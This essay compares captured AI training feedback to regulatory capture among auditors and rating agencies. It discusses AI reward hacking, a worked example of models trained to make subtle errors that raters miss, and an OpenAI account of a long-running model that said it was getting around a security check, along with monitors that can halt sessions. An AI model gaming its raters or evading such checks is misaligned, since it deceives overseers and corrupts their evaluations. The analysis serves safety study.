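# Reform after scandal as a model for correcting captured AI feedback

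## Captured feedback, and the case for correcting it as failures appear

Companies that build AI systems have people compare a model's answers, then train the model towards the answers those people prefer. The company, its customers and sometimes a regulator later use the same kind of judgment to decide whether the finished system is fit to use. A system's feedback channel is the route by which these judgments reach the people who train, license or correct it.

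Feedback is captured when it comes to reflect the interests, or the optimization, of the party being judged. The term comes from the study of regulation, where economists call an agency captured once it serves the industry it oversees. Company auditors, credit rating agencies and aircraft certifiers have all had a version of this problem, because they came to depend on the firms whose accounts, bonds or aircraft they judged. AI feedback can be captured even without fees or friendships, because training a model on approval can teach it to win approval without doing the work.

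Many people who build or study AI expect to deal with captured feedback by watching for failures and fixing their causes. The three older professions are a natural test of that expectation. They did regain at least some of their independence, but much of the recovery came only after a bankruptcy, a market collapse or a crash had made the loss plain. Their history may therefore show only that people correct capture once the damage is done.

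### Training on approval

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a language model that already writes fluent text. They have it produce two or more answers to the same prompt, and human raters mark the one they prefer. Nobody can rate the enormous number of answers that training requires, so the developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer x a score r(x), and the standard assumption ties scores to choices like this:

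probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Finally, the developers train the original model by trial and error to write answers with a high r, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its original way of writing.

The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want, and nothing in this procedure measures whether an answer is true or useful. Proxies become less reliable when someone optimizes for them. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975, and its popular form, Goodhart's law, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The score can be written as r(x) = q(x) + e(x), where q is true quality and e is the error in the score. Among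 ordinary answers, a high r mostly means a high q. But a search for the highest r finds answers with a large e as readily as answers with a large q, and as quality gets harder to improve, more of the gain comes from e. When a system scores well this way without doing the intended task, researchers call it reward hacking.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for Columbia University's Knight Institute, mentions a well-known case in which a program trained to race boats learned to circle one area forever, hitting the same targets for points instead of heading for the finish line. The score had failed, but the judgment of anyone watching was intact, so they could see that something had gone wrong and fix the score.

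RLHF removes or at least compromises that spectator, because the proxy is now the judgment of the people who would have noticed the drift.

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. In 160 of the wrong answers the mistake is plain, and raters catch every one. In the other 40 the mistake is subtler, such as a genuine reference that does not support the claim, and raters miss 10% of these, or 4. They count 196 errors, so the measured error rate is 19.6%, close to the true 20%. The model is then trained on the raters' approval, which a plain mistake never gets and a subtle one gets one time in ten. On questions the model cannot answer correctly, training therefore favors subtle mistakes. Once all 200 wrong answers are subtle, raters catch 180 and miss 20, so the measured rate falls to 18% while the true rate stays at 20%.

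That is a modest distortion, and it would stay modest if raters missed subtle errors at random, but they probably don't. The errors they miss tend to share features, such as a reference that is tedious to look up or a mistake near the end of a long answer, and training reinforces those features. If the miss rate climbs to 50%, the measured error rate drops to 10%. At a 90% miss rate it drops to 2%, which would look like a tenfold improvement on a company's charts even if the true error rate hadn't changed. The true rate can even rise. If raters also mark down some correct answers because they are dull or unwelcome, and approve them only 60% of the time, a subtle mistake that passes 90% of the time scores better than those answers, and training starts to replace right answers with wrong ones.

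Hiring more raters of the same kind does nothing about this, since they share the blind spot and merely measure the wrong number more precisely. An outside signal does help, meaning evidence of failure that the captured channel cannot suppress. Narayanan and Kapoor give a medical example with the same structure, though nobody had captured anything. The hospital software firm Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal validation. Its use on real patients supplied the outside signal, showing that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions in testing had relied on conclusions doctors had already reached.

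### The argument for iterative correction

People who favour correcting AI as failures appear would accept most of the above, and some would cite the sepsis tool as their best evidence. They argue that because nobody can write a perfect proxy in advance, developers should deploy in steps, watch closely, and repair the proxy or the system each time something breaks.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, makes this case at length. OpenAI used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to match people at essentially all cognitive tasks, as arriving in a single moment. It therefore thought safety meant treating existing systems with more caution than their power warranted, and at first withheld its GPT-2 model for that reason. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make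 the next system safe is to learn from the current one. This policy, which it calls iterative deployment, exposes threats that laboratory tests miss and gives society time to adapt.

OpenAI presents this as more than trial and error. It says that the best time to act is before a risk fully materializes, it stacks several safeguards so that all of them must fail before harm occurs, and it warns that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones. It also reports that AI-written critiques have helped people notice flaws in a model's output during RLHF. In the example above, a good critic might cut the raters' miss rate from 10% to 1%. That would slow the drift a great deal, provided the critic did not share the raters' weaknesses, but subtle mistakes would still be rewarded more than obvious ones.

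OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example. Staff had limited, monitored access to a model built to work alone for very long stretches, and it misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity and restored access.

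This supports iterative correction about as strongly as the method's defenders could hope, though it was an easy case in one respect because the failures were visible. In at least one of them, the model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around a security check. Replaying known failures also gives little evidence about failures that nobody spotted the first time, and the people who made the repair graded it themselves.

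Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, raised a different objection to the 2025 statement. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought it tilted the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That burden of proof is especially worrying if feedback is captured, because incriminating evidence is then scarce.

OpenAI's position has since moved some way towards its critics. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, the company says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. It cites aviation and nuclear power as the models, and concedes that matching their rigour will be difficult. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from that November, keeps the iterative approach but starts the checks earlier, with containment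 during research, close monitoring during internal use and further defences at public release.

David Robinson thinks this is still too little. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major model launches before he resigned, and in October 2026 he called for safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it does pause training or hold back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson's comparison is awkward because those industries learned their caution from disasters that killed thousands of people, as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* briefly notes. He wants AI companies to adopt what those industries learned without repeating their errors. That seems reasonable where the lessons carry over,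 but it leaves open what to do about failures peculiar to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor are similarly confident in correction, but their argument depends much less on the good conduct of AI companies. They expect AI to spread slowly through high-stakes work, as electricity and computers did, and they think this protects people because a system has to prove itself on less critical tasks before anyone trusts it with critical ones. On their view, if a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, people would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor see deception by AI systems as an engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, such as the ability to inspect a model's internals.

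Their main policy recommendation is resilience, which they take from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens and define as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. In practice, this means setting up early warning systems, mandatory reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers before harm arrives, so that the damage stays small. They restated the case in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), this time mainly about misuse. They point out that computer worms once did billions of dollars of damage, and that the remedy was better patching, automated testing and rewards for reporting bugs, not restrictions on who could own a computer. They acknowledge that for a while teenagers could knock major websites offline, and that earlier government action might plausibly have reduced the harm.

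Captured feedback mainly weakens the ladder of tests, in which a system qualifies for harder jobs by passing easier tests. A pass is evidence of fitness only if the test is reliable, and a system trained on its testers' approval will tend to pass where they cannot check its work. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on existing institutional controls, from financial controls to safety regulation, to catch what developers miss. But the record of those controls, which include the work of auditors and aircraft certifiers, is in question.

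*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, an online essay, offers a much gloomier defence of iteration. It answers John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who argues that rewarding good-looking behaviour also rewards hiding problems. The essay imagines a near-ideal laboratory, with paranoid security, experts probing the model's internals and a wise person in charge, and asks whether it could iterate its way to a machine that fully accepts correction. It roughly guesses a 25% chance of ruin from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what to aim for. Multiplying the chances of escaping each (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3) gives about an 11% chance of escaping all three. The figure is exploratory, and the goal is far more demanding than a well-behaved chatbot. A more practical reply to the essay contends that market feedback drives real progress where a fair share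 of customers can recognize a problem, and that fields without such a check mostly stall or end up faking progress.

### Two readings of reform after scandal

Auditing, credit rating and aircraft certification have all gone through what may be called the scandal-driven reform cycle. The evaluator comes to depend on those it evaluates. A failure too public to explain away exposes the dependence, the public and legislators react, and new rules restore some of the evaluator's independence. The rules often weaken once attention moves elsewhere. The reform lag is the time from the first visible failure to a binding rule change.

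On the hopeful reading, the cycle of scandal and reform corrects mistakes. Institutions found their errors and adopted better rules, while markets and air travel carried on. Narayanan and Kapoor use the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010 to make a similar point. Automated trading probably contributed to the crash, which led to new curbs such as circuit breakers that halt trading when prices swing too far.

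The unhopeful reading starts from the same events and looks at their order. Before each scandal the channel was still issuing favourable judgments, and outsiders who relied on them paid for the discovery. There is a selection problem as well. The known cases of capture are largely those in which an outside signal eventually arrived, so a high rate of correction among them says little about captures that never produced a crash or a default. Some of those may be harmless. Others may just be costing people money or health in ways that nobody has traced. (The bias also runs the other way, since a reform that prevents a disaster leaves little for historians to notice.)

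Correction after the fact works if the failure becomes visible, someone outside the captured channel can act, the damage is survivable, and the reform lasts. These conditions determine which reading applies to a given case, and to AI.

Failures are much easier to see in some technologies than in others. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the first Knight Institute essay, contrast transport with social media. When a vehicle fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. When a social media feed harms its users, it is extremely hard to show that the feed was the cause, and the research remains contested. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. An assistant that gives millions of people slightly worse advice than they think they are getting looks much more like social media.

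Seeing failures is of little use unless someone independent has the power to respond. In OpenAI's account of its long-running model, the company found the failures, decided what counted as serious and approved putting the model back into use. Narayanan and Kapoor would like governments to do more, but their 2026 Knight Institute essay calls the American record on resilience "underwhelming". They could not point to any concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing requirements, which people on both sides of the AI risk debate support.

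Correction after a failure also depends on the damage being recoverable. Investors can recover from a fraud, at least collectively, and an airline industry can recover from a crash. But OpenAI itself describes a range of possible AI failures that extends to irrecoverable loss, and Robinson argues that an irreversible loss of control over AI would be far worse than any single reactor meltdown. Iterative correction therefore needs warning shots, limited failures that prompt action before a much worse one, and the reform lag must be shorter than the time between the two.

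Durability is the condition people most easily forget, because reforms weaken years later, with little notice. Rules can loosen under pressure from the firms they govern. In AI, a fix can also decay while the rules stay the same, as models improve and old patches stop working, a worry that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has developed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, provides for revision so that it can keep up with new evidence. This also makes the policy easy to relax, and OpenAI both writes it and would benefit from relaxing it.

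## Auditing after Enron and Carillion

A listed company's managers write its accounts, and an outside accounting firm checks them and gives shareholders an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's finances. Investors and lenders who will never see the books rely on that opinion. But the company pays for it, and until 2002 the managers of American companies usually chose the auditor, negotiated the fee and could switch firms if they were unhappy.

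Linda DeAngelo, an accounting scholar, explained in 1981 how this gives the client a hold over the auditor. A firm that already knows a company's books can do the next audit more cheaply than a newcomer, and switching is a nuisance for the company too, so the incumbent earns a comfortable profit for as long as it stays. The client can threaten to take that profit away. Suppose an audit earns the firm $3 million a year in profit and would normally continue for ten more years. The managers want the firm to approve a doubtful figure, and refusing carries a 50% chance of losing the client. Refusing then costs the firm $15 million on average. If approving the figure would cost the firm $500 million once the problem was exposed, approving is still more profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 3%.

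The usual reassurance before 2001, that a big audit firm had too much to lose from a scandal, left out the incentives of individual partners. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest firms, took in about $9 billion worldwide in 2001, and well under 1% of it came from Enron, the Houston energy trader. But David Duncan, the partner who ran the Enron audit, had built his career on that one client, and a scandal was a remote risk that he shared with the whole firm.

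Auditors can also lean towards the client without meaning to. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which professional auditors judged ambiguous accounting cases, and some of them were asked to imagine that the company had hired them. Those auditors were on average 30% more likely to find that the accounts complied with the rules, although no real fee depended on their answer.

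### The SEC's 2000 rule and Enron's fees

During the 1990s the big accounting firms sold their audit clients more and more non-audit services, such as computer systems and tax advice. Some took over a client's internal audit department and then checked their own work. Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, thought auditors could not stay independent of companies that bought so much else from them. In June 2000 the SEC proposed to ban most of these sales.

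Andersen, Deloitte and KPMG fought the proposal. Members of Congress wrote to the SEC in support of the industry, and Levitt later recalled threats to the agency's budget. Kenneth Lay, Enron's chairman, wrote to defend his company's arrangement, under which Andersen did the external audit and much of the internal audit work.

Levitt compromised that November. The final rule let auditors keep selling computer systems to audit clients under certain conditions and do up to 40% of a larger client's internal audit work. In exchange, companies had to publish what they paid their auditors for the audit and for other services.

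That disclosure let anyone see in the spring of 2001 that Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for its 2000 audit and $27 million for other work, including tax advice and tasks close to the audit. Few people who could have acted on the figures seem to have done so. Andersen's partners knew more than the public did. In February 2001 a group of them met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client, and chose to do so. The notes of the meeting mention the aggressive structure of Enron's transactions and the prospect of fees reaching $100 million a year. Weeks later, Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist who had objected to some of its accounting, and Andersen took him off Enron matters.

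Enron cut its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion in October 2001, restated several years of profits in November and filed for bankruptcy on December 2. It had kept an investment-grade credit rating until days before the filing. The official check on Andersen, Enron's auditor, was then peer review, in which the big firms examined each other's work. No major firm had failed a review in more than twenty years. Deloitte reviewed Andersen and passed it about a month after the bankruptcy.

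### What Congress changed in July 2002

Even Enron might not have produced a strong law by itself. The House passed a mild bill in April 2002, and a tougher Senate version looked stuck until June, when the telephone company WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted hiding $3.8 billion of expenses. The Senate then voted 97 to 0 for the tougher bill. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30, about nine months after Enron's first write-down, which is a short reform lag by the standards of financial regulation.

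The act bans auditors from selling audit clients most of the services that Levitt had targeted, including systems design and internal audit. Auditors may still give clients tax advice if the company's audit committee approves it. That committee, a group of directors with no other ties to the company, now hires the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work, so the finance chief no longer formally controls the contract. The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must each leave the client after five years. Auditors of larger companies must also report on the internal controls meant to keep the accounts accurate.

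Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to replace peer review. The board registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects a sample of audits and disciplines offenders. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. No more than two of its five members may be accountants. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so a company unhappy with the board's work cannot stop paying. The SEC appoints the members and approves the budget.

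These changes reduced managers' influence over auditors but kept the payment that caused the trouble, since each company still picks and pays its own auditor. Audit partners rotate, but their firm can stay for decades. In 2011 the PCAOB raised the possibility of requiring companies to change audit firms from time to time. Auditors and their clients objected, and in 2013 the House voted 321 to 62 to forbid such a rule. The PCAOB dropped the idea.

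Congress may also have addressed the wrong problem. Roberta Romano, a Yale law professor, reviewed the research on consulting fees in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) and concluded that most studies found no link between those fees and worse audits. She argued that a frightened Congress had adopted a ban that the evidence did not support. The ban may still have been worthwhile, because investors could no longer trust an auditor with a contract like Andersen's, but it shows the risk of designing reforms around the most visible feature of one scandal.

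A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002 of obstructing justice by shredding Enron documents. The firm gave up auditing listed companies that August, so it never worked under the new law. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Andersen's collapse had reduced the big five accounting firms to four, and officials had reason to fear losing another. That is probably part of why prosecutors accepted a $456 million settlement from KPMG in 2005 instead of indicting it for selling illegal tax shelters.

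### Whether inspections improved audits

PCAOB inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the files and question the staff. They record a serious deficiency when the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion, even if the accounts were right.

Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, studied something close to a natural experiment. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect the auditors of foreign companies that list their shares in the United States, but for years China and several European countries would not let its inspectors in. Their reasons had to do with sovereignty and secrecy, so audit quality is unlikely to explain which countries refused. Lamoreaux found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report weak internal controls, and that their clients showed fewer signs of earnings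 management.

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, 2020) compares auditors and clients that inspections reached at different times. After inspections began, share prices responded more strongly to surprises in reported earnings, which suggests that investors had come to trust the reports more. This is good evidence that inspections changed investors' expectations, but weaker evidence about audit quality, because investors could go on trusting inspectors who were no longer thorough.

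In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox report that when inspectors found more faults in a firm's reviews of internal controls, the firm afterwards gave more failing grades to clients whose accounts turned out to contain errors. It also charged more, presumably because it was doing more work.

All of these researchers relied on proxies for audit quality, as anyone outside the firms must. Their results still agree, and Lamoreaux's comparison is especially hard to explain unless inspections do some good. On this evidence, the reform after Enron improved audit quality. It also gave audit firms a new number they badly wanted to reduce, the share of inspected audits with deficiencies.

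### How KPMG beat the inspectors

The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order whose facts the firm admitted, describes a 2014 report in which the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it had inspected. That was 46%, up from 34% the year before. KPMG made better inspection results a priority.

In May 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB team that inspected it. Before leaving, Sweet had copied the confidential list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year, along with the inspectors' planned focus areas and selection criteria. Partners quizzed him about inspections over lunch on his first day. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, who ran the firm's audit quality group, told him the next day to "remember where [your] paycheck came from". Middendorf had the whole list within days.

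The list arrived after KPMG had locked almost all of that year's audit files, so the firm could change little in them. It used the list to prepare partners for inspectors' questions, and had Sweet pass the selection criteria to a consultant who was building a model to predict which audits the PCAOB would pick next.

The following March, the firm got a list while it could still change its audit files. Jeffrey Wada, an inspections leader angry at missing a promotion, telephoned Cynthia Holder, a former PCAOB colleague now at KPMG, and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients. KPMG had already published its opinions on them, but professional standards allowed 45 days to assemble the final files. Middendorf and other senior partners had staff review the files of seven banks on the list for anything inspectors might criticize and send the audit teams suggested changes. One partner disguised this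 as routine work on all 35 banks in a KPMG programme that monitored audits of loan-loss allowances, the money banks set aside for loans that may go bad.

KPMG's results improved dramatically. Inspectors had no comments that year on general loan-loss allowances, an area where they had regularly faulted the firm, and they singled out two of the reworked bank audits as successes worth studying. When the PCAOB learned of the leak, it inspected ten other KPMG bank audits instead, and six were deficient in their work on loan-loss allowances. Ten banks are a small sample, but the same firm did the work in the same year, so the gap is a fair measure of how much the leak helped. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Thomas Whittle, CPA* (2021), the improvement was so large that Whittle, the partner responsible for the firm's inspections, worried about how to explain a relapse if no list arrived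 the next year.

In February 2017 Wada supplied a list of 47 clients while their audits were still under way. Middendorf called it "information that's too good not to use". KPMG never got the full benefit, because Sweet warned a partner about a coming inspection and she suspected that the firm had inside information. Her concerns reached management, KPMG reported the matter to the PCAOB, and the scheme ended. Conscience and internal reporting exposed it without a bankruptcy or accounting scandal, which is evidence for their value as a safeguard. But the discovery depended on one clumsy warning to someone with scruples, after the PCAOB's own methods had missed the scheme for two years.

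The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in June 2019, partly for cheating on the firm's internal training exams. Auditors had shared answers, including on courses that the SEC had ordered after an earlier failed audit. Some staff also lowered the pass mark by editing the web link that opened the exam, and certain auditors passed with fewer than 25% of their answers correct. This is a clear human example of reward hacking. In 2022 the SEC fined EY $100 million after auditors there cheated on the ethics part of their licensing exams.

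Prosecutors eventually abandoned the criminal cases against Middendorf and Wada. In March 2019 a jury acquitted both men of conspiring to defraud the SEC but convicted them of wire fraud. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both stayed free on bail while they appealed. Wire fraud requires the theft of property, and the Supreme Court later narrowed the meaning of "property" in an unrelated case. In July 2023, in a filing attached to the Second Circuit's *Motion Information Statement*, prosecutors conceded that a regulator's confidential plans did not qualify and that the convictions should be thrown out. That December the appeals court agreed to send the cases back for dismissal, as King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023) reports.

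Defendants who had pleaded guilty benefited too. In January 2024, the judge in *United States v. Middendorf* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2024) set aside the plea and conviction of David Britt, the partner who had disguised the file reviews. *Ex-KPMG Exec, Ex-Oversight Staffer Get Convictions Vacated* (Jarvis, 2024) reported two more vacated convictions the next month. The rulings depended on the definition of property and did not clear anyone of obtaining the lists. They did not affect KPMG's penalty, which rested on professional rules.

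The inspection programme had improved audits, if the research is right, but KPMG had found that it could raise its score without improving its audits. Both can be true because an inspector can check only a sample. Firms have reason to do every audit well as long as they don't know which files the inspector will open. Once a firm knows, it can put all its effort into those files and neglect the rest. Developers who test AI models face the same problem when test questions leak into the training data, and they too cannot tell from the score alone whether quality has improved. The PCAOB's remedy of replacement inspections is also useful for AI, since developers can retest a model on questions it has not seen.

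KPMG has since begun locking its files within two business days of an audit report. This prevents the kind of late changes made in 2016, but it does little about inspectors who hope for jobs at the firms they inspect.

### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

The leak cast doubt on the PCAOB's own independence, and the SEC replaced the entire board in late 2017. Later changes to the board were partly political. The SEC removed the chairman and most of the board in 2021, after a change of president, and all but one member after the next change. Congress had already been cutting back the 2002 law, notably by exempting smaller and newly listed companies from the auditor's report on internal controls. These changes are consistent with the legal scholar John Coffee's view that reforms erode once public anger fades.

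In 2025 the House went much further and passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The Senate removed that clause. The SEC then used its existing powers to cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, with steeper cuts to its members' pay (SEC, 2026). SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the commission still valued better audits, but he described the fee that funds the board as a tax on companies. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board's 2027 budget still needs the SEC's consent.

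The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent forty years at EY, one of the Big Four audit firms, before he retired in 2019. The SEC (2026) presented his experience as a qualification, and it is one, because a regulator needs people who know how audits work and nearly all of them learned it at the firms. But Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that his board has proposed to drop a 2024 requirement that the largest firms bring in an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, and Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026) reports that in August the board planned to close its investor advocate's office.

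Meanwhile the big four's inspection results improved sharply. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined in both 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% and then 5%. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), a Columbia Law School site, reports these figures and treats the improvement as suspicious. It puts the odds of a fall from 20% to 8% by chance at about 1 in 14,000, given 64 inspected audits at each firm. That calculation treats the samples from the two years as comparable, but the PCAOB picks its cases by confidential criteria, and a change in those criteria could move the rate without any change in the audits or in the inspectors' standards.

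Even when inspectors select audits in the same way, the published deficiency rate depends on more than audit quality. It is roughly the share of inspected audits that are deficient, times the share of those that inspectors catch, times the share of their findings that stay in the final report. If 25% of inspected audits are deficient and 80% of those deficiencies are caught and published, the published rate is 20%. It falls to 8% if firms cut the share of deficient audits to 10%, but also if firms change nothing and only 32% of deficiencies are caught and published.

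The firms may well have improved. Deficiencies were already falling before the new board arrived, and the previous board, which was imposing record fines, was still in place when auditors did most of the work inspected in 2025. A sudden drop is also possible because a firm that finds a fix for a common fault can apply it to hundreds of audits at once. In October 2026 PCAOB staff reported continued improvement in 2025 across a broad range of firms, according to *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026). EY's own report claims the firm's biggest improvement ever, according to *EY reports improved audit quality* (Cohn, 2026). Neither the PCAOB nor EY is a neutral judge of whether audits have improved.

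The Blue Sky post questions whether every big firm could improve so much at the same time. Extending the earlier trend gives an expected rate of 14% to 17% for 2025, well above 8%. The timing also looks odd. A year earlier, the PCAOB dated all four reports the same day. This time it dated Deloitte's and KPMG's reports in May, PwC's in June and EY's in late July. Firms can challenge draft findings before the board, and the post suggests that some may have done so successfully. It quotes the law firm King & Spalding telling auditors that there had never been a better time for such challenges.

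This explanation is an inference, and the post's author calls any answer speculative. There is no public record of a deleted finding. The law keeps draft reports and firms' objections confidential, so the public sees little beyond the dates and the final percentages. A report could be late for an innocent reason, and a successful challenge could mean the inspectors were wrong.

The secrecy is a serious defect in the reform, whichever explanation is correct. Congress meant the inspection reports to give outsiders a view of audit firms that the firms could not control, and for most of the board's life the reports seem to have done so. Now outsiders can't tell whether the number reflects better audits or a more lenient board. The post suggests that audit committees ask their auditors what changed between draft and final reports, and that Congress use its power to demand the records. Otherwise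 the public will have to wait for restated accounts or a large corporate failure, which may take years and, as in 2001, would come after investors had relied on the audit opinions.

### Carillion and the bill that Britain dropped

Britain's scandal came in January 2018, when Carillion, a construction company that ran hospitals, schools and prisons for the government, went into liquidation. KPMG's British firm had audited Carillion for all 19 years of its existence, for about £29 million, and never qualified its opinion. The regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), had inspected KPMG's audit of the 2016 accounts. It later emerged that KPMG staff had made up minutes of meetings to show the inspectors, and in 2022 a tribunal fined the firm £14.4 million for misleading them over Carillion and another client. KPMG staff in Britain had also gamed a test of auditors, using forged paperwork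 rather than a leak.

Four major reviews followed in 2018 and 2019. Solicitors Journal's *Government scraps audit reform* reports that Sir John Kingman, who examined the FRC, concluded that it was not fit for purpose and lacked clear statutory authority. Successive governments promised a law. The bill would have created a new regulator with stronger powers, held directors to account for their reporting duties and redefined which companies' audits matter most to the public, according to *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026) from ICAEW, the institute that represents chartered accountants in England and Wales.

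The government dropped the bill in January 2026, eight years after Carillion collapsed. In his letter to the Business and Trade Committee (2026), the minister Blair McDougall cited the cost to business and a shortage of parliamentary time. He also argued that reform had become less pressing because audits and their regulation had improved considerably since the collapse.

The FRC reported "continued improvement" in audit quality in July 2025, according to CPIA. It had been imposing heavier fines and getting the big firms to separate their audit practices from their consulting. ICAEW's chief executive, Alan Vallance, called audit quality "vastly improved" since 2018. If the FRC and Vallance are right, Britain got much of the benefit of reform from the pressure of a scandal and the prospect of a law, without passing the law. That would support the hopeful reading, since people would have corrected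 the problem as quickly as ordinary supervision allows.

Vallance did not draw McDougall's conclusion, though. He was disappointed by the decision and wanted the FRC to have all the powers it needed. Professions rarely ask for a stronger regulator to police them, which makes his testimony on both points more believable. *Cancellation of audit reform bill 'extremely concerning'* (Hinks, 2026) reports that the head of the Institute of Directors and other business leaders also protested. A critic in Board Agenda's *Ditching audit reform risks UK reputation* (2026) objected that calling reform less pressing leaves the same misconduct in place and makes it less likely to be spotted.

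The improvement also took place while auditors expected a tougher law, and nobody knows how much of it will outlast that expectation. The main evidence for the improvement comes from the FRC, which is grading the results of its own supervision. McDougall wrote that the government would still put the regulator on a proper statutory footing as soon as parliamentary time allowed. Kingman had recommended that in December 2018.

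## Credit ratings after Enron and the 2008 crisis

Credit rating agencies grade bonds on how likely the borrower is to repay. They share the auditors' central problem, because the borrower usually chooses the agency and pays its fee. Governments have also written the grades into financial rules, so a generous grade can be worth money to investors as well as to the borrower, a problem auditors mostly lack.

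The Standard & Poor's (S&P) scale runs from AAA down through AA+, AA and AA− to D, for default, and each step is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or above are investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or junk. S&P, Moody's and Fitch dominate the business.

### Who pays for a rating, and who wants it high

Investors used to pay for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' manuals. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and S&P followed in 1974, probably in part because photocopiers had made it easy to share a manual without buying one. This arrangement, known as issuer-pays, is still the norm.

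Moody's began charging bond issuers four years before S&P did. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that S&P gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did during those years, and that the difference disappeared once S&P charged issuers too.

When issuers pay for their own ratings, those ratings can drift upwards even if every analyst is honest. Suppose three agencies are each equally likely to rate a bond one notch too high, correctly, or one notch too low. If the issuer can see all three ratings and publish only the highest, the published rating is too high about 70% of the time, and by two thirds of a notch on average. A company that commissioned several evaluations of an AI model and published only the best one would bias the published result upwards in the same way.

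Investors should resist inflated ratings because they bear the losses, but financial rules give them less reason to. In the 1930s American regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating agencies considered speculative. Later rules used ratings to set how much capital, or shareholders' money, a firm must hold against losses. From 2002 an American bank with $100 million of ordinary home loans needed $4 million of capital, but with $100 million of AAA securities made from such loans it needed only $1.6 million. If the securities paid slightly more because the market doubted their rating, the bank earned the extra income and still had the lower capital requirement. Frank Partnoy, a legal scholar, argued in 1999 that the agencies were by then selling regulatory licences more than information.

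### Enron's rating and the 2006 Act

Moody's, S&P and Fitch all rated Enron investment grade until November 28, 2001, four days before its bankruptcy, although its shares had lost more than 90% of their value that year. The agencies said, correctly, that Enron had lied to them. They also knew that some of Enron's debt contracts required early repayment if its rating fell to junk, so a downgrade would itself help cause Enron to fail. Egan-Jones (2026), a small agency then funded by investors' subscriptions, says it warned about Enron before its larger rivals did.

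In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress rewrote the rules for auditors but asked the SEC only to study the rating agencies. The agencies seem to have raised their standards anyway. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) reviews earlier research that found stricter and more accurate ratings from 2002, and more timely downgrades. Embarrassment and the threat of a law may have been enough to improve corporate ratings for a while, much as British auditors improved after Carillion without a new statute.

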